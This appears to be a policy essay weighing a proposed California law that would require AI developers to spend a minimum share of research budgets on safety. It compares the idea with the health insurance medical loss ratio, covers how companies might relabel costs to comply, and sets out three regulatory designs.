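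Becker argued for the bill by asking who would board an aeroplane that had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison shows how large he thinks the danger is, but it isn't an argument for a spending rule in particular. Aviation regulators check whether an aircraft is safe to fly, and they couldn't tell that from the share of the manufacturer's research budget that went to safety.

Most of California's other plans concern what developers do, not what they spend. At a hearing in late October, legislators promised a "comprehensive" package of AI bills for the next session, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended state safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdowns, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The summary in *California Strengthens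 Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) includes no spending minimum. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) reports that Newsom wants legislators to pass his proposals within 30 days, before he leaves office.

California now has the beginnings of a system for verification. Newsom recently signed SB 813, on private verifiers, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. Both concern assessments of AI systems, so Becker's bill would have to extend them to spending.

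### One third of research budgets

The idea of a fixed share is at least three years older than Becker's bill. In October 2023, prominent researchers urged AI companies and governments to put at least a third of their AI research funding into safety and ethical use, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern machine learning. The journal *Science* published a version of their appeal in May 2024.

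*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of work that safety spending would fund. The first aims to make AI systems reliable, which includes catching false but convincing answers, making models behave predictably in new situations, understanding how they work internally, and reducing bias. The second would help society manage the risks through tests for dangerous capabilities, better risk assessment, and defences against misuse.

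The researchers' definition is broader than the category used for Anthropic's 6% figure, so Anthropic would report a higher share under it, though probably still well below a third.

Bengio and colleagues call a third "comparable to" what companies and funders spend on making AI more capable. That is only roughly right, since a third is half of the remaining two-thirds. They also don't derive the fraction from an estimate of what the research would cost. They seem to use it to say that safety should be one of the main purposes of AI research, which is reasonable to ask for but a weak basis for a legal percentage.

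They didn't ask for a percentage set by law either. They addressed the request to large technology companies and public funders. They wanted governments to impose legal liability for foreseeable harms and to require developers to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. They expected liability, evaluations and safety cases to give companies a reason to invest in safety. Becker would directly require companies, but not public funders, to make the investment.

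### Why competition might justify a minimum

The main argument for a legal minimum is that a company that spends more on safety than its rivals has less money to compete with them. Suppose two developers each have $10 billion for research and spend 5% of it on safety, which leaves each with $9.5 billion for new capabilities. If one raises its safety share to 20%, it has $8 billion left, and its rival can spend 19% more on capabilities. If the law requires both to spend 20%, each has $8 billion left and neither falls behind the other.

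Safety research also helps companies that didn't pay for it. If one developer publishes a good method for detecting deception in models, its competitors can use the method for free. Each company therefore has a reason to spend less than would be best for all of them together.

Anthropic has warned investors that safety research competes with model development for computing and staff, which suggests that the trade-off is real. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have responded by calling on developers to agree, with independent checks, to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Such a pact would limit capabilities directly, whereas a spending minimum would fix only safety's share.

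The argument is also weaker for profitable safety work, because a company gains from it whatever its rivals do. If such work counts toward the minimum, companies will use it first to meet the requirement. A minimum would make the most difference if it counted only research that competition discourages, such as work on risks from models that nobody has built yet.

A minimum also has to apply to the competitors that matter. A Californian law could cover any developer that does business in the state, but not a Chinese company that does no business there. Congress could also override the law. Saxena reported in September that one title of a federal draft from June 2026 would pre-empt state laws on how developers build AI models. The pre-emption would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and could remove Becker's minimum altogether.

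Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. Depending on the final wording, California could keep a spending minimum but lose the reports and verification needed to enforce it.

### What could go wrong

The most obvious danger is that AI developers would relabel other expenses as safety spending. A developer just below a legal minimum would have much the same incentive as the Chinese companies that relabelled other expenses as research to get a tax cut. Relabelling would also be easier, because safety is a vaguer category than research.

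Supporters can reply that Becker's bill includes independent verification. But verification wouldn't help much if the rule for what counts as safety spending were as broad as OpenAI's later reading of its 20% pledge.

Raising the minimum quickly would probably lead to waste. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so companies forced to spend more at the same time might mostly bid up salaries or run expensive experiments of little value. Legislators could phase the minimum in and let grants to universities count towards it. But the rule would still penalise efficiency, because a company at the minimum that halved the cost of the same monitoring would have to spend the savings on something else.

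*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how one developer might divide its computing between research, safety and customers during a period of rapid AI progress. One good strategy moved compute from customers to safety, and did more of the safety work early on. Customers received 11.5% less service than they otherwise would have, and the strategy came within 0.91 percentage points of the best one tested that could also cut research. The result depends on simplifications, such as the assumption that safety knowledge grows with the share of compute spent on it, regardless of the absolute amount. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the law should require the same percentage every year, or assume that safety spending can come only from the research budget.

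**Spending is also a poor measure of safety**, and a decision to delay a dangerous model wouldn't count towards the minimum. Supporters can reply that too little safety research gets done without a requirement, even if spending doesn't prove safety. That is a fair reply as long as nobody treats compliance as evidence that a model is safe to release.

**Large companies could gain an advantage** because they can spread the cost of records and audits over bigger budgets. A company with many products can also more easily assign costs it doesn't want to call research to other parts of its business. A size threshold would deal with the first problem. For example, the FRONTIER Act's top category would cover only about five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But the threshold wouldn't fix the second problem, because Google would still have far more ways to reclassify costs than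 a company that only develops models.

### What happened in health insurance

American health insurance offers the closest working precedent. The medical loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical claims. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required a ratio of at least 80% for plans sold to individuals and small employers, and 85% for plans sold to large employers. An insurer that falls short must rebate the difference. In an example from Healthcare Economist's *What was the impact of regulating markups for US health insurance?* (2023), an insurer that charges $100 and provides $75 of care would owe a $5 rebate.

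Congress had the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, define the categories rather than insurers, subject to approval by the federal health department. Under the resulting rules, insurers count spending on improving the quality of care alongside claims and subtract certain taxes and fees from the premium total. Insurance agents lobbied for years to have their commissions left out of the calculation, but commissions still count as administration.

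The rules effectively exempt very small plans, because a few expensive patients could swing their ratios, and make an adjustment for medium-sized ones. Since 2014, the calculation has used a three-year average, which reduces the effect of a single bad year. An AI standard could use a similar average, so that a developer that does most of its testing before a release doesn't pass one year and fail the next.

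Insurers began reclassifying costs before the rule took effect. In April 2010, Senate committee staff reported that the insurer WellPoint had reclassified more than $500 million of administrative expenses as medical. The health department tightened the definitions again in 2022, after its examiners found insurers counting general overhead as quality improvement and paying bonuses to doctors and hospitals to avoid rebates.

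An insurer that owns clinics can also pay them generously, count the payments as claims, and keep the profit inside the group. An AI company could do something similar by buying safety tools from a sister company at a high price.

*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) provides the best evidence on what the minimum did. It points out that the rule caps an insurer's margin as a percentage but not its profit in dollars. With an 80% minimum, an insurer that collects $100 in premiums can keep up to $20 for administration and profit. If medical costs and premiums both rise by a fifth, it can keep up to $24. An insurer that bargains hard with hospitals may therefore earn less.

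An insurer with $100 of premiums and $75 of claims can comply by paying the $5 rebate, cutting its premium to $93.75, or letting claims rise to $80. Congress wanted cheaper insurance, so it would have preferred either of the first two. Cicala and colleagues note that rebates exceeded $1 billion in the first year, but they found that insurers adjusted mainly through higher claims.

Cicala and colleagues used the rule's introduction as a natural experiment, looking at how far insurers were below the minimum. They found that claims costs rose nearly one-for-one with that shortfall. Costs rose by 7% in the market for individual plans and 2% in the market for group plans, while premiums didn't change.

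Claims may have risen because patients received more care or because hospitals charged more for the same care, so the increase isn't necessarily waste. Cicala and colleagues decline to judge the overall effect on welfare. They argue that even if the whole increase came from higher prices, a full assessment would have to include what insurers saved by negotiating less.

Both sides of the AI dispute can use this result. The minimum raised spending on claims by almost exactly as much as the law required. That was a disappointment in insurance, because Congress wanted lower prices, but supporters of a safety minimum could call it a success, because they want spending to rise. However, the study didn't measure whether patients became healthier, and a safety minimum could likewise raise spending without making AI safer.

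The AI version would also be easier to game. An insurer's claims are mostly payments to outsiders, and its premiums come from customers, so both totals have independent records. A developer's safety research and its total research are largely internal, and the company sorts both. Suppose a law required 15%, and a developer spent $600 million of its $10 billion research budget on safety:

| Response | Safety research | Total research | Real change |
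|---|---|---|---|
| Move $900 million from capabilities to safety | $1.5 billion | $10 billion | More safety work, less capability work |
| Add new money for safety | $1.66 billion | $11.06 billion | More safety work, the same capability work |
| Relabel $900 million of capability work | $1.5 billion | $10 billion | None |
| Book $6 billion of research as a cost of serving customers | $0.6 billion | $4 billion | None |

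An auditor would probably notice if $6 billion left the research budget in one year. The developer could also reach about 15% by relabelling $400 million of research as safety and moving $3.3 billion of other research out of the budget, which would be harder to spot.

### Three designs

A law could require developers only to report their safety spending. It could also set a benchmark and require developers below it to explain why, or require all developers to meet it. The costs below are for the same $10 billion developer and assume a benchmark of 15%.

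| | Report only | Report and explain a shortfall | Fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Records and an audit, probably a few million dollars a year | The same, plus the explanation | The same, plus $900 million moved to safety |
| Gain from misclassifying | A better public image | Also avoids an awkward explanation | Also avoids required spending and penalties |
| If safety work gets cheaper | The share falls, and readers may misunderstand why | The company can explain | The company must spend on something else |
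| Main weakness | Companies can ignore criticism | Stock explanations | A bad number or definition becomes law |

Reporting alone costs little and lets companies stop safety spending that isn't working. It may not change much, since public scoring hasn't led the largest developers to disclose their compute. But it would produce figures under a common definition, which legislators would need to choose a sensible percentage.

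The middle design resembles Britain's corporate governance code, which has let listed companies depart from its provisions since the 1990s if they explain why. It suits safety spending because a company may have good reasons for a low share, such as a cheaper method or an unusually large research budget. But the British regulator has often complained about vague, standard explanations, and AI companies could easily give the same kind.

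Requiring the explanation could also cause legal trouble in the United States, given the Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's climate laws. A law would probably be safer if it required only facts, such as how many staff and chip-hours moved between projects.

A fixed minimum is the only one of the three that directly addresses competition. It is also the most expensive and gives companies the strongest reason to manipulate the figures. Most developers may already meet a low minimum, while a minimum of a third would force huge sums into a category that nobody has yet defined well. California would do better to start with reporting and test the definitions for a few years before it considers a minimum.

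Any later minimum should cover spending that is hard to fake. A government could require developers to spend a small percentage of their research budgets on grants to independent safety researchers, and collect any shortfall for a common research fund. Like insurance rebates, these payments would leave the company and appear in someone else's accounts. Auditors would still have to check that the recipients were independent.

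The percentage would have to start low, because the $900 million gap in the example is far more than the small field of outside researchers could absorb quickly. A 1% requirement would raise $100 million a year from that one developer.
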